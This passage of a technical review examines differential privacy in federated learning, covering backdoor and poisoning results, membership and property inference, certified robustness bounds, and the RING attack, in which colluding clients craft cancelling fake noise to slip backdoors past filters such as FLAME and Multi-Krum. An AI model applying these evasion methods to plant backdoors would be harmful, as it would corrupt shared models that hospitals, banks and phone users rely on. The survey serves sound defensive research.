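Both kinds of DP beat the weaker defences on all four data sets, but the study's introduction understates the loss of accuracy when it calls it limited. Accuracy at reading digits on EMNIST fell from 92% to 62% (69% in one passage), and either figure is too low for the model to be much use. On Reddit, accuracy fell from 19% to 15%, a loss of about a fifth. Relaxing $\varepsilon$ to 7.5 for local DP and 8 for central DP brought EMNIST accuracy back up to 82% and 83%, but the backdoor's success rate also rose, to 47% and 38%.

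It is also unclear how much the noise contributed to the drop in backdoor success. On EMNIST, it had almost no effect. The 37% success rate for norm bounding comes from a bound of 5, while central DP at $\varepsilon = 3$ used a bound of 3. With a bound of 3 and no noise, the success rate was 7%, compared with 6% for central DP, and main-task accuracy stayed around 90% instead of falling to 78%. With a bound of 5, the success rate was 37% for clipping alone and 38% for central DP.

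On CIFAR-10, by contrast, noise reduced the backdoor's success rate from 26% to 8% when both defences used a clipping bound of 10. On Reddit, at the same bound, the rate fell from 62% to 40%. So noise can help, but an experiment that compares DP with an undefended model, or with looser clipping, will overstate the noise's contribution.

A second series of tests had more attackers, and all 100 EMNIST clients took part in every round. Central DP cut the success rate of ten attackers from 67% to 20%, while main-task accuracy fell from 98% to 82%. Local DP cut the success rate of 30 attackers who followed the protocol from 97% to 35%, while main-task accuracy fell from about 96% to 70%. Norm bounding kept accuracy higher, at 91% with 50 attackers, but the backdoor still worked 47% of the time.

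### What the same defences did against privacy attacks

Naseri and colleagues tested membership inference with four clients on CIFAR-100 (small photographs), Purchase100 (shopping records) and Texas100 (hospital discharges). They used the attack described earlier that raises the model's loss on a chosen record. When the server runs this attack, it can also cut one client off from the others' contributions, so that client's model retains more of the client's own data.

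On CIFAR-100, the server guessed membership correctly 91% of the time without a defence and 53% under local DP at $\varepsilon = 8.6$, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Central DP cannot protect against the server, which sees every update before noise is added. A malicious client guessed correctly 75% of the time without a defence, 55% under local DP and 52% under central DP at $\varepsilon = 5.8$. The client's accuracy fell from 68% to 54% and 55% on Purchase100, and from 66% to 58% and 52% on Texas100, under local and central DP respectively.

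Norm bounding, by contrast, lowered the client's score on CIFAR-100 only from 75% to 74%, and weak DP lowered it to 71%. This confirms that a defence can work well against backdoors while barely protecting privacy. Real DP again reduced accuracy, which fell on CIFAR-100 from 82% to 68% under local DP and to 69% under central DP.

The formal guarantee at $\varepsilon = 8.6$ allows an output to be up to about 5,400 times as likely with a record as without it, so it can't explain why the attack failed. The noise happened to disrupt this attack, but a better attack might still work, as happened in the NIST exercise.

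These results also do not show that one model can be protected against both threats at once, because no single model faced both attacks. The membership tests and the backdoor tests used different data sets and different values of $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ was between 6 and 8, roughly the range that was enough to protect against membership inference, backdoors on EMNIST and CIFAR-10 still succeeded 38% to 48% of the time. An operator who wanted both kinds of protection would presumably need the smaller $\varepsilon$ and have to accept the lower accuracy.

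Property inference still worked under both forms of DP. The clients trained a model to recognise gender from photographs of faces, and the attacker tried to tell from the updates whether a batch contained people of a certain race. The AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a batch with the property above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing. With five clients, the AUC was 0.97 without a defence, 0.95 under local DP and 0.94 under central DP. With 30 clients, it was 0.48 even without a defence, so the attack was already no better than guessing.

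Local DP was unlikely to help, since here it protects only single records. Central DP should protect everything a client holds, but with few clients the noise overwhelms the signal. At $\varepsilon = 4.7$ with ten clients, the model recognised gender only 57% of the time. At $\varepsilon = 8.1$ its accuracy rose to 83%, but the attack's AUC also rose to 0.85, close to the 0.87 it reached with no defence. Hospitals that train a model in a small group face the same problem.

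### When attackers leave out the noise

The results for local DP above assume that the attackers clip their gradients and add noise like everyone else, though they have no reason to. Naseri and colleagues also tested attackers who skipped both steps, and found that the backdoor was then more successful with local DP than with no defence. Accuracy on the main task also fell, from about 96% to 76% on EMNIST with 30 attackers.

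They explain this through the training problem each client solves. DP restricts the models an honest client can reach, while an attacker who ignores it can choose from all of them and so has more influence on the aggregate. In simpler terms, clipping and noise make the honest clients' updates weaker and less consistent, while the attacker's updates stay as strong as before.

When clients run DP-SGD in their own training, honest clients keep their privacy guarantee, but the benefit against backdoors depends on the attacker running it too. DP-SGD clips the gradient of each record, and the server can't tell from a client's update whether that happened. Under central DP, the server clips the updates it receives, so a malicious client can't avoid it.

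### From a privacy guarantee to a certificate

*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves limits that hold for any attack by up to a certain number of malicious clients, whereas experiments can only test attacks that someone has thought of.

Their proof relies on group privacy. Take a clean data set $D$ and a poisoned one $D'$ in which $k$ clients are malicious, and replace the clients one at a time. Under client-level DP, each replacement can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ and add at most $\delta$. The earlier factors also multiply the earlier additions, so after $k$ steps

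$$P[M(D) \in A] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in A] + \frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta$$

The guarantee for a group of $k$ clients therefore has $k\varepsilon$ where the guarantee for one client has $\varepsilon$.

The same limit applies to the model's confidence. For a given input, let $F_A$ be the confidence in the top class and $F_B$ the confidence in the runner-up, both averaged over the randomness of training. With $\delta$ near zero, $k$ attackers can divide $F_A$ by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$ and multiply $F_B$ by at most the same factor. They cannot change the prediction as long as

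$$e^{-k\varepsilon} F_A > e^{k\varepsilon} F_B$$

With $\delta$ included, this holds for every $k$ strictly below

$$K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon} \ln \frac{F_A\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}{F_B\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}$$

When $\delta$ is close to zero, the formula simplifies to $K = \ln(F_A/F_B)/2\varepsilon$. The 2 appears because attackers can lower the top class's score and raise the runner-up's at the same time. The table applies the formula to four hypothetical models with increasingly strong privacy.

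| $\varepsilon$ | Confidence in top class | Confidence in runner-up | $K$ | Attackers certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.08 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 4.05 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 1 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, for instance, two attackers can change the confidence of either class by a factor of at most $e^{1}$, or about 2.72. The top class's confidence is then at least 0.80 / 2.72 = 0.29 and the runner-up's is at most 0.10 × 2.72 = 0.27, so the prediction doesn't change. With a third attacker, the factor is 4.48, and the runner-up could overtake the top class.

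More privacy helps at first because each attacker has less influence. But it also requires more noise, which makes the model less confident and its predictions easier to change, and this eventually outweighs the benefit. Lowering the privacy parameter from 0.1 to 0.02 makes each attacker five times weaker in the formula, but it shrinks the logarithm of the confidence ratio about seventeenfold, from 0.81 to 0.05.

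Group privacy also shows that the formal guarantee explains little of the EMNIST results above. If the server picks clients at random, one malicious client among the 24 in every round corresponds to about 100 malicious clients among 2,400. For a group of 100, an $\varepsilon$ of 3 becomes 300, which is too large to give a meaningful guarantee. The drop from 88% to 6% was measured against one attack, and no theorem guarantees the same drop against another.

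### A limit on how far the attack can get

A certified prediction is all or nothing. Xie and colleagues therefore also prove a limit on partial success, which they call certified attack inefficacy and which extends a result by Ma and colleagues for centralised training. For a backdoor, the inefficacy $J$ is the model's average loss on triggered inputs when the attacker's chosen answer counts as correct. A high value means the model rarely gives that answer. If $J(D)$ is the value for a model trained on clean data and $\bar{C}$ is the largest loss possible, then $k$ attackers cannot bring it below

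$$J(D') \ge \max\left\{ e^{-k\varepsilon} J(D) - \frac{1-e^{-k\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta \bar{C},\; 0 \right\}$$

With $\delta$ near zero and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, two attackers can reduce the loss to no lower than 37% of its clean value, and four to no lower than 14%. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, four attackers can reduce it to no lower than 67%. The formula also gives the minimum number of attackers needed for a given effect. Halving the loss takes at least two attackers at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and at least seven at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

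Xie and colleagues report that stronger privacy always improves this limit, whereas it does not always improve certified predictions. The improvement follows from the formula if $J(D)$ stays the same. In principle, noise could also lower $J(D)$, because a model that guesses between two classes gives the attacker's answer half the time without any attack. This effect did not reverse the trend over the range they tested, but a high limit has little value if the model is not useful.

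### What the certificates cover in practice

The main tests used easy tasks: telling 0 from 1 in handwritten digits (MNIST), aeroplanes from birds (CIFAR) and positive tweets from negative ones (Sentiment140). The image tests used 200 clients and the tweet test used 805. To keep $\varepsilon$ low, Xie and colleagues used only one to three federated rounds to train the models whose predictions they certified, and started the CIFAR model from one already trained without privacy on a related public data set.

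The results have the same hump as the invented example. On MNIST, the certificates covered the most attackers, about four, at $\varepsilon = 0.63$, where clean accuracy was still 97%. On CIFAR, the best $\varepsilon$ was about 0.15, where the average model classified only 64% of images correctly, compared with 82% without noise and 50% for guessing. On the tweets, the best $\varepsilon$ was about 0.22, where accuracy was 55%, compared with 64% without noise.

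Even perfect confidence would not have helped much on MNIST. With the paper's $\delta$ of 0.0029 and $\varepsilon$ of 0.63, a model that gives the top class a confidence of 1 and the runner-up 0 has a $K$ of 4.5, so the guarantee covers at most four attackers.

For CIFAR, the theorem's guarantees can also be compared with results from real attacks. Certified accuracy is the share of test images whose correct classification no attack by $k$ clients can change. The last column shows the measured accuracy when five clients multiplied their backdoored updates by 100.

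| $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy without attack | Certified, $k=2$ | Certified, $k=3$ | Certified, $k=5$ | Measured, five attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 88.1% | 17.7% | 1.4% | 0% | 87.4% |
| 0.65 | 87.4% | 28.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 87.2% |
| 0.53 | 86.5% | 37.8% | 11.5% | 0% | 87.1% |
| 0.32 | 85.2% | 48.5% | 21.9% | 0.4% | 84.5% |

Undefended averaging fell to 55% under the same attack. The private models lost no more than three percentage points under any of the four attacks in this comparison, even with ten attackers. But filters such as Krum and Multi-Krum kept 86% to 88% under the backdoor attack without any noise, so the measured results alone would be a weak argument for DP. DP adds a guarantee, but hardly any of it was left with five attackers out of 200. The gap between 0% and 87% means that stronger attacks exist, that the proof is too pessimistic, or both. Xie and colleagues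 leave this open.

The results were worse under more realistic conditions. When clients' data differed more from one another, the model became less confident and the certificates covered fewer attackers. With all ten classes of digits or objects, acceptable accuracy required a larger $\varepsilon$, which again left a small $K$.

Computing the certificates also weakens the privacy guarantee. $F_A$ and $F_B$ are averages over many possible training runs, and nobody can compute them exactly for a neural network. Xie and colleagues estimate them by training the model many times, 1,000 for their main results. Every run uses the private data, so by simple addition 1,000 runs at $\varepsilon = 0.63$ give a total $\varepsilon$ of 630. Training only once keeps $\varepsilon$ at 0.63 but doesn't give the operator a good estimate of $K$.

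Fewer runs mean a larger margin of error. With 1,000 runs, 99% confidence in each estimate requires subtracting 0.048 from the top class's estimate and adding 0.048 to the runner-up's. In the invented example, this would reduce the number of certified attackers at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ from four to two. As a compromise, they offer 70 runs on CIFAR at $\varepsilon = 0.145$, which certifies about four attackers with 80% confidence and brings the total $\varepsilon$ to 10.15. An $\varepsilon$ of 10 is a weak formal privacy guarantee. Tighter accounting than simple addition would lower the total, but the operator still has to choose between a private model and a well-supported certificate.

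### Who has to be trusted

The client-level certificates hold whatever malicious clients send, provided the server clips every update and adds the right noise. But noise added by the server protects privacy only against people who see the global model, not against the server itself. Xie and colleagues name this as a limitation and leave local DP, as well as the case in which only attackers skip the noise, to future work. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) examines poisoning under local DP.

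Xie and colleagues also prove certificates for record-level DP, where each client adds its own noise. Here $k$ is the number of poisoned records, not malicious clients, and attackers may change their data but must otherwise follow the protocol. They defend this assumption by pointing out that phones often run a fixed training program supplied by the operator. The assumption is reasonable for an ordinary user who feeds bad data into an app, but much less so for someone who can modify the app. The opt-out tests described above cover the second case.

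The choice of unit also greatly affects the number of poisoned records. At an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.4 on MNIST, record-level DP certified robustness to up to 12 poisoned records. Client-level DP certified robustness to about five malicious clients, who could together hold about 1,250 poisoned records. The figure of five seems inconsistent with the maximum of about four reported at $\varepsilon = 0.63$, but either figure allows for far more than 12 poisoned records. The comparison is rough because the record-level test had only ten clients.

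### Newer certificates

Later work on certification has partly moved away from DP. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) describes DP's statistical guarantees as applying only in limited poisoning scenarios. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) makes a similar remark and then presents certificates for standard training without noise. Federated certificates don't need DP either. Xie and colleagues mention an earlier method that trains hundreds of global models on different subsets of clients and takes a majority vote.

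*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) keeps DP and gets more out of it. A training procedure satisfies DP for many pairs of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at once, with a smaller $\delta$ for each larger $\varepsilon$. The curve of all these pairs is its privacy profile, $\delta(\varepsilon)$. A certificate built on a single pair throws the rest of the curve away. If $p_1$ is a lower limit on the probability of the top class and $p_2$ an upper limit on that of the runner-up, the new condition for a safe prediction is

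$$\max_{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon}\big(p_1 - \delta(\varepsilon)\big) + \max_{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon}\big(1 - p_2 - \delta(\varepsilon)\big) > 1$$

The left side adds the lowest probability to which the attacker can push the top class and the lowest probability of any answer other than the runner-up. If the sum is more than 1, the top class must still be ahead. Each maximum is taken over the points on the curve to get the best limit. The profile covers the whole group of poisoned records, so the method does not have to multiply a one-record guarantee by the size of the group.

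Each certificate from Xie and colleagues covers one fixed input. That input can be an image with a trigger in it, but the operator doesn't know the trigger, and certified accuracy was measured on clean images. The 2026 method covers an attacker who adds or removes a number of training records and also alters the test image by a limited amount. It does this by adding noise to the test image as well as to the training and combining the two privacy profiles into one.

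In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the new analysis gave stronger certificates for DP-SGD than an earlier one. The new analysis still requires many trained models, and the number of cases to check grows with the number of poisoned records. The training is also centralised, so the results do not yet cover malicious clients who take part in repeated rounds.

For federated learning, Xie and colleagues suggest combining DP with robust aggregation. They argue that their certificates would still hold, because processing an output further cannot weaken its privacy guarantee. This argument covers anything the server does after adding the noise, such as repairing the finished model, but a filter that runs before the noise needs a new proof, for the reason given earlier. If clients add the noise first, the filter has to find malicious updates among noisy ones, a difficulty that Li and colleagues exploit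 to hide backdoors.

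## The view that privacy noise hides backdoors

Under local differential privacy (DP), clients add their own noise, which can hide the differences that most filters use to recognise malicious updates. *Bridging Differential Privacy and Byzantine-Robustness via Model Aggregation* (2022) warns that Gaussian noise can make regular gradients indistinguishable from malicious ones. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) describes the same conflict for banks and hospitals, which need both privacy and protection from malicious updates. Noise that weakens a backdoor may therefore also keep a filter from removing it.

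In experiments, strong client noise hides backdoors from several well-known filters. The effect fades as the noise gets weaker, and it doesn't arise when only a trusted server adds noise. These filters also don't check whether the noise looks like what honest clients would add, and a server that does check may do better.

### How noise blinds a filter

Li and colleagues compared pairs of client updates by distance and cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Without noise, attackers' updates closely resembled one another because the attackers all train towards the same hidden behaviour. Honest updates resembled one another less, and attackers' updates differed more from honest updates than from each other. When every client added DP noise, all the cosine similarities were close to zero, and the distances became large and overlapped.

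This is how random vectors behave in a space with many dimensions. If a model has $d$ weights and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each, the noise vector is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ long. Two independent noise vectors are almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity that typically differs from zero by only $1/\sqrt{d}$. If two attackers send the same gradient of length $s$, each with its own noise, the expected similarity of their updates is about

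$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma^2 d}$$

In the settings that Li and colleagues used for handwritten digits (MNIST) at $\varepsilon = 1$, a client has about 500 images and clips each gradient to a maximum length of 10, so its gradients sum to a vector at most 5,000 long. The noise added to that sum has a standard deviation of about 452 per weight. In a hypothetical model with a million weights, the noise vector would be about 452,000 long, 90 times as long as the longest possible gradient sum.

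Two attackers who send identical gradients of that maximum length then have an expected similarity of 0.0001. The similarity between unrelated noise vectors differs from zero by about 0.001 by chance, so the server can't detect the attackers' resemblance. At $\varepsilon = 5$, the noise is about a quarter as strong, the similarity rises to 0.002, and the attackers begin to stand out.

The noise weakens the evidence of a backdoor much more than the backdoor itself. It is spread over a million directions, and its size along the direction the attackers push is typically only about 452, while their push can be as large as 5,000. A server could easily spot the attackers by measuring updates along this direction. But filters don't have access to it, so they compare whole updates, and the noise in all the other directions hides the attackers' push.

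### Earlier attacks that exploit privacy noise

Researchers had studied how attackers exploit privacy noise before anyone applied the idea to federated backdoors. Much of this work is on surveys and usage statistics collected under local DP. In the simplest protocol, people answer a yes/no question truthfully with a probability a little above one half, and falsely otherwise. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ that probability is 52.5%, so the analyst has to magnify the small surplus of truthful answers about twentyfold to recover the real share of "yes".

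Suppose 100 of 10,000 people want to inflate the result, although their true answer is "no". If they lie but still randomise their answers, they raise the estimate by one percentage point on average. If they skip the randomising step and all send "yes", they raise it by about 10.5 points.

Cheu, Smith and Ullman proved a general version of this in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (2019), for protocols in which each user sends a single message. When privacy is strong or the number of possible answers is large, an attacker who controls a small fraction of the users can completely obscure the distribution of everyone's data. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (2019) is another early study.

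Weaker privacy doesn't necessarily prevent data poisoning. For estimates of means and variances, *Fine-grained Poisoning Attack to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (2022) found that earlier attacks worked when $\varepsilon$ was small, while its own attacks worked better when $\varepsilon$ was large, meaning weaker privacy. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Range Query Protocols* (Liao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied queries that count how many people fall within a range. Malicious users had 5 to 10 times the influence of normal ones, partly because a routine correction step amplified their false data. *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (2025) looks for remedies.

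Federated averaging has no such magnifying step, because the noise in the updates tends to average out. But it shares another of these protocols' weaknesses, since the server can't tell whether a client drew its noise at random.

*Adversarial Classification Under Differential Privacy* (Giraldo, Cardenas and colleagues, 2020) studies how an attacker can hide false data in privacy noise. In its example, a road sensor counts cars, and successive readings normally differ by at most $c$. An alarm set at that limit prevents an attacker from inflating the count by more than $c$ per reading. DP noise makes genuine readings vary more, so the operator has to raise the limit, say to $1.1c$, and tolerate false alarms 1% of the time. The attacker can then add 10% more per reading, and can occasionally exceed the new limit because the resulting alarm looks like a false one.

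They also work out the largest bias an attacker can introduce while keeping the false data statistically close to honest noisy data. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily a test can tell two distributions apart, and require it to stay below a limit $\gamma$. For Gaussian noise, their general solution simplifies to a shift of the mean by

$$\Delta = \sigma\sqrt{2\gamma}$$

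Doubling the noise therefore doubles the bias an attacker can hide at the same risk of detection. *Adversarial Classification under Gaussian Mechanism* (2022) extends this theory.

*Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning* (2020) noted that DP noise masks clients' updates and makes it hard to detect Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many clients. *DeSMP* (Hossain, Islam and colleagues, 2021) presented a stealthy poisoning attack that exploits DP noise. *Adversarial Analysis of the Differentially-Private Federated Learning in Cyber-Physical Critical Infrastructures* (2022) extended this idea to systems such as power grids and included a defence that learns how to set the privacy level. *Exploiting Gaussian Noise Variance for Dynamic Differential Poisoning in Federated Learning* (Hossain, 2025) used an adaptive attack to evade anomaly detection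 and keep the model from converging. Separate theoretical work, including *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021), finds that DP noise and robust aggregation conflict more as models grow.

### Three strategies against six filters

Hiding a backdoor in the noise is harder than hiding false data, because the noise also weakens the backdoor. Li and colleagues first tested two simple strategies. In one, attackers add DP noise like everyone else, perhaps because they can't alter that part of the software. In the other, they send their backdoored updates without noise.

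They then propose an attack called RING, which combines the advantages of both. The attackers coordinate false noise that looks like ordinary DP noise in each update but cancels when the server adds the updates together. The masks in secure aggregation cancel in the same way, but they hide honest data. RING works on top of an existing backdoor method, and the attackers don't need to know which filter the server uses.

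The tests used three image data sets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and one of tweets (Sentiment140), spread unevenly over 120 clients. Each round included 30 clients, normally six of them malicious, and the attackers poisoned half of their data. The filters were DeepSight, Multi-Krum, FLAME, FreqFed, FLShield and MESAS, which clusters updates by six statistical measures. Multi-Krum received the true number of attackers, which a real server wouldn't know.

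The table gives MNIST results at $\varepsilon = 5$, in percent. "Kept" is the retention rate, the share of updates that passed the filter, first for malicious clients and then for honest ones.

| Defence | Obey: success | Kept | Skip: success | Kept | RING: success | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | – | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| DeepSight | 96 | 100 / 100 | 11 | 4 / 100 | 100 | 100 / 99 |
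| Multi-Krum | 77 | 36 / 57 | 100 | 98 / 42 | 100 | 97 / 42 |
| FLAME | 69 | 37 / 59 | 11 | 2 / 70 | 100 | 92 / 44 |
| MESAS | 80 | 88 / 78 | 100 | 89 / 95 | 98 | 79 / 84 |
| FreqFed | 12 | 7 / 69 | 100 | 98 / 42 | 100 | 85 / 46 |
| FLShield | 82 | 37 / 40 | 92 | 45 / 44 | 100 | 40 / 38 |

DeepSight and FLAME caught almost every attacker who skipped the noise, but Multi-Krum kept 98% of the malicious updates and only 42% of the honest ones. Multi-Krum selects the updates closest to the others, which favours clients that add no noise. In the example with a million weights, two noisy updates are about 640,000 apart, while a noisy update and one without noise are only about 452,000 apart.

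Masking weakened for obedient attackers as the noise fell. FLAME kept 41% of their updates at $\varepsilon = 1$, 37% at $\varepsilon = 5$ and 10% at $\varepsilon = 10$, while FreqFed kept 42%, 7% and 6%. Both filters also kept more of the honest updates as the noise fell, so they separated the two groups better. Masking also failed at $\varepsilon = 5$ when all clients had similar data, with both filters keeping only 2% of the obedient attackers' updates. Ordinary DP noise can hide a backdoor, but not reliably at moderate privacy levels.

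Across all the data sets and filters, RING's average success rate was 90.3%, compared with 57.5% for obedient attackers and 51.9% for those who skipped the noise. Each of the two simpler strategies works very well against some filters and fails against others. An attacker who knew the filter could pick the better one, which would give an average of 93% for the six filters in the table, compared with almost 100% for RING. Much of RING's advantage is that the attacker doesn't have to know the defence.

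The effect of the cancellation itself is less clear. If all updates count equally, six attackers among 30 clients supply a fifth of the noise variance. Cancelling their noise lowers the standard deviation of the noise in the sum by only about 11%, since the honest clients' noise remains. Li and colleagues don't separate this effect from the effects of other differences between RING attackers and obedient ones.

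The success of obedient attackers also seems to contradict Naseri and colleagues, who found that local DP cut a backdoor's success rate to 10% on handwritten digits. But local DP may well stop a small, faint attack and fail against a larger one. Naseri and colleagues changed a single pixel, and their main test had one attacker among 24 clients. In the MNIST test here, the trigger was a white square covering 64 of the image's 784 pixels, and obedient attackers succeeded 97% of the time with six attackers among 30 clients, but 41% of the time with two.

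Some of the models were also inaccurate. In the CIFAR-10 tests that report accuracy at $\varepsilon = 20$, the model classified at most about 36% of ordinary images correctly, even without a filter. The tweet models were right about 52% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nobody is likely to deploy models this inaccurate, so MNIST, where accuracy was about 90%, is the more relevant test.

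### What RING needs in order to work

RING needs at least two attackers in the same round, and two are often not enough. With two, the false noise in one update must be the exact opposite of the noise in the other, which is easy to notice. Against two attackers on MNIST, MESAS kept 5% of the malicious updates, and the attack succeeded 4% of the time. On the tweets, FLAME kept 1%, and the attack succeeded 25% of the time. With four attackers, the success rates rose to 93% on MNIST and 95% on the tweets. The other four filters did not stop even two attackers, who succeeded more than 90% of the time on both data sets.

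Most of the experiments used a fixed schedule that put the attackers in the same rounds. When the server picked clients at random and 5% of all clients were malicious, it picked two or more attackers in only half of the rounds. The MNIST backdoor then succeeded between 21% and 72% of the time, depending on the filter. With 20% malicious clients, it succeeded at least 97% of the time.

Compromising 20% of a large population of phones would be difficult. *XFED* (2026) cites that figure as typical of what a successful poisoning attack needs. It adds that phones join and leave unpredictably and that a central command server can expose the attackers. If 0.1% of phones are malicious and each round uses 1,000 phones, about a quarter of rounds will include two or more attackers, usually only two or three. A few colluding hospitals in a cross-silo system would be in the same round far more often.

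The attack also needs enough noise from honest clients to hide in. At $\varepsilon = 10$ on MNIST, RING's success rate fell to 14% under Multi-Krum and 11% under FLAME and FreqFed, because the filters removed more than 90% of the malicious updates. It stayed above 99% under the other three. On the tweets, no filter stopped RING at $\varepsilon = 10$, so the amount of noise the attack needs depends on the task.

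A tighter clipping bound had a similar effect. With a bound of 1 instead of 10, Multi-Krum, FLAME and FreqFed kept RING below 20% on MNIST. DP noise scales with the bound even when the gradients are short, so a lower bound gives the same formal privacy with less noise to hide a backdoor. But accuracy under these filters fell to between 59% and 67%, and attackers who skipped the noise still got past Multi-Krum every time.

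RING can't make a weak backdoor method strong. When the attackers split the trigger among themselves, RING succeeded only 33% of the time on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 1$, even with no filter. Without RING, attackers who added the required noise reached 22%, and those who skipped it reached 25%. RING helped more with a backdoor written into weights that honest clients seldom change, reaching 98% compared with 28% for attackers who added the required noise.

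Li and colleagues also say that RING doesn't apply to central DP, where honest updates contain no noise for attackers to imitate. Local DP that protects a client's whole data set would still add noise to hide in, but Li and colleagues did not test that case.

### Countermeasures and their costs

Three filters kept more malicious updates than honest ones, but a server couldn't reliably fix this by reversing their decisions, because Li and colleagues found that the pattern depends on the data. When they distributed the tweets among clients differently, FLAME went from favouring RING's updates to detecting them, so a reversed filter would have accepted the malicious updates.

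A server could also discard updates at random, so that the false noise no longer cancels completely. Li and colleagues compared the leftover noise with that of obedient attackers. If each of $m$ attackers' updates survives with probability $f$, and all of them work as one group, the ratio of the expected squared lengths is about

$$\frac{m-1}{m}(1-f)$$

When there are four attackers and a quarter of the updates are randomly discarded, the squared length of RING's leftover noise is about 19% of that of the obedient attackers' noise. In the experiment, randomly discarding updates reduced RING's success only slightly and reduced the model's ordinary accuracy more.

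A strict deadline might exclude attackers because they need time to coordinate. Li and colleagues estimate that one CIFAR-10 round would take an honest client about 5.9 seconds and a RING attacker about 6.7. A deadline could separate them only if all clients had nearly identical hardware and connections. With ordinary phones, it would mostly exclude people with slower devices.

In another test, adding noise at the server on top of the clients' noise reduced RING's success from 99.91% to 42.45%, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary digits from 88.24% to 11.18%, close to guessing. Honest contributions carry both their own noise and the server's, while the attackers' false noise has already cancelled out.

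Li and colleagues left out defences that repair the model after training, including the combined defences of Fenaux and colleagues, so the results don't show that every existing defence fails against RING.

### Filters that take the noise into account

*Can Differential Privacy Hinder Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning?* (2025) found that detection can still work under strong noise. The experiments used 10 clients, and up to three were malicious and flipped labels or reversed the signs of their model's weights. The server tested each new global model on secret data and raised an alarm if the model's errors increased. Even at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the server correctly judged whether an attack was under way about 97% of the time on MNIST, 98% on network traffic and 88% on data from connected devices.

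These attacks are much easier to notice than a backdoor, which leaves ordinary accuracy intact and so wouldn't trigger this alarm. The attackers also didn't collude. The noise did interfere with identifying the malicious clients, which the server did by comparing each update's distance from the average. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the gap between malicious and honest clients shrank by 48% on the network data and by 81% on the device data.

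The study argues that noise matters less in larger networks because it averages out over more weights. This is true if the malicious change is spread over all the weights and the noise per weight stays the same as the model grows. But DP-SGD limits the length of each record's gradient regardless of the number of weights. A larger model therefore has more total noise but doesn't allow a longer malicious gradient, which makes whole updates harder to compare.

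*Practical Differentially Private and Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning* (2023) uses the privacy noise to check updates. It sets up DP so that the noise in an honest update has a much larger norm than the gradient, and the server rejects any update that doesn't look like a short vector plus the prescribed noise. This check catches an attacker who skips the noise, and a further step deals with malicious updates that pass. Li and colleagues did not test RING against this design.

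With a group of $m$ attackers, RING's false noise has $(m-1)/m$ times the variance of real DP noise. The gap may be noticeable in a large model, although Li and colleagues call it subtle. With six attackers, the false noise is about 9% shorter than real noise, whose length over a million weights varies by less than 0.1%. A server that knows how much noise each client should add could notice the difference, but attackers who expect a length check might adapt to it.

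The cancellation leaves a trace that is harder to avoid. If $m$ noise vectors of equal length add up to zero, their average pairwise cosine similarity must be $-1/(m-1)$. That is −0.2 for six attackers, whereas independent noise in a model with a million weights stays within a few thousandths of zero. Existing filters mostly look for updates that are too similar or too far from the rest. A check for updates that oppose each other too strongly might expose RING, at least when the noise vectors are much longer than the gradients. The attackers could cancel less of their noise, but they would lose some of the benefit. This argument is theoretical, and only an experiment could show how well such a check works with real clients.

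*Giskard* (2026) avoids the masking problem by combining updates inside a cryptographic protocol and adding noise afterwards. In a test on handwritten characters with 24% malicious participants, it reached 63.1% accuracy under an attack meant to ruin the model. Two robust aggregation rules applied to updates with local DP noise had accuracies of 16.0% and 10%. The comparison used $\varepsilon = 100$, which gives almost no formal privacy, and did not test a backdoor attack.

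Clients could also prove cryptographically that they generated their noise correctly. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (2024) offers such proofs for local DP mechanisms in general, but describes an existing proof of correct DP-SGD training as unsuitable for local use. *VDDP* (2025) addresses a similar problem with servers. If several servers each add part of the noise, colluding servers can choose noise that looks correct individually but cancels in the total. This destroys the privacy guarantee and exposes private data, rather than planting a backdoor.

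Proofs of correct noise would force attackers to follow the protocol, which would rule out both RING and skipping the noise. But in the MNIST tests with six attackers and no filter, attackers who followed it still succeeded 77% of the time at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 97% at $\varepsilon = 5$.

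## What backdoor detection must see and what that costs in privacy

The filters in the previous section had access to every client's update, however noisy. Under secure aggregation the server receives only the sum of the updates, so most backdoor filters fail because they need to compare individual updates. Turning secure aggregation off lets the filters work again, but it also lets the server run privacy attacks on each client separately. How much privacy clients lose depends on how well the sum was protecting them, which is often less than one would expect from the cryptography.

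### Why a sum can't identify the attacker

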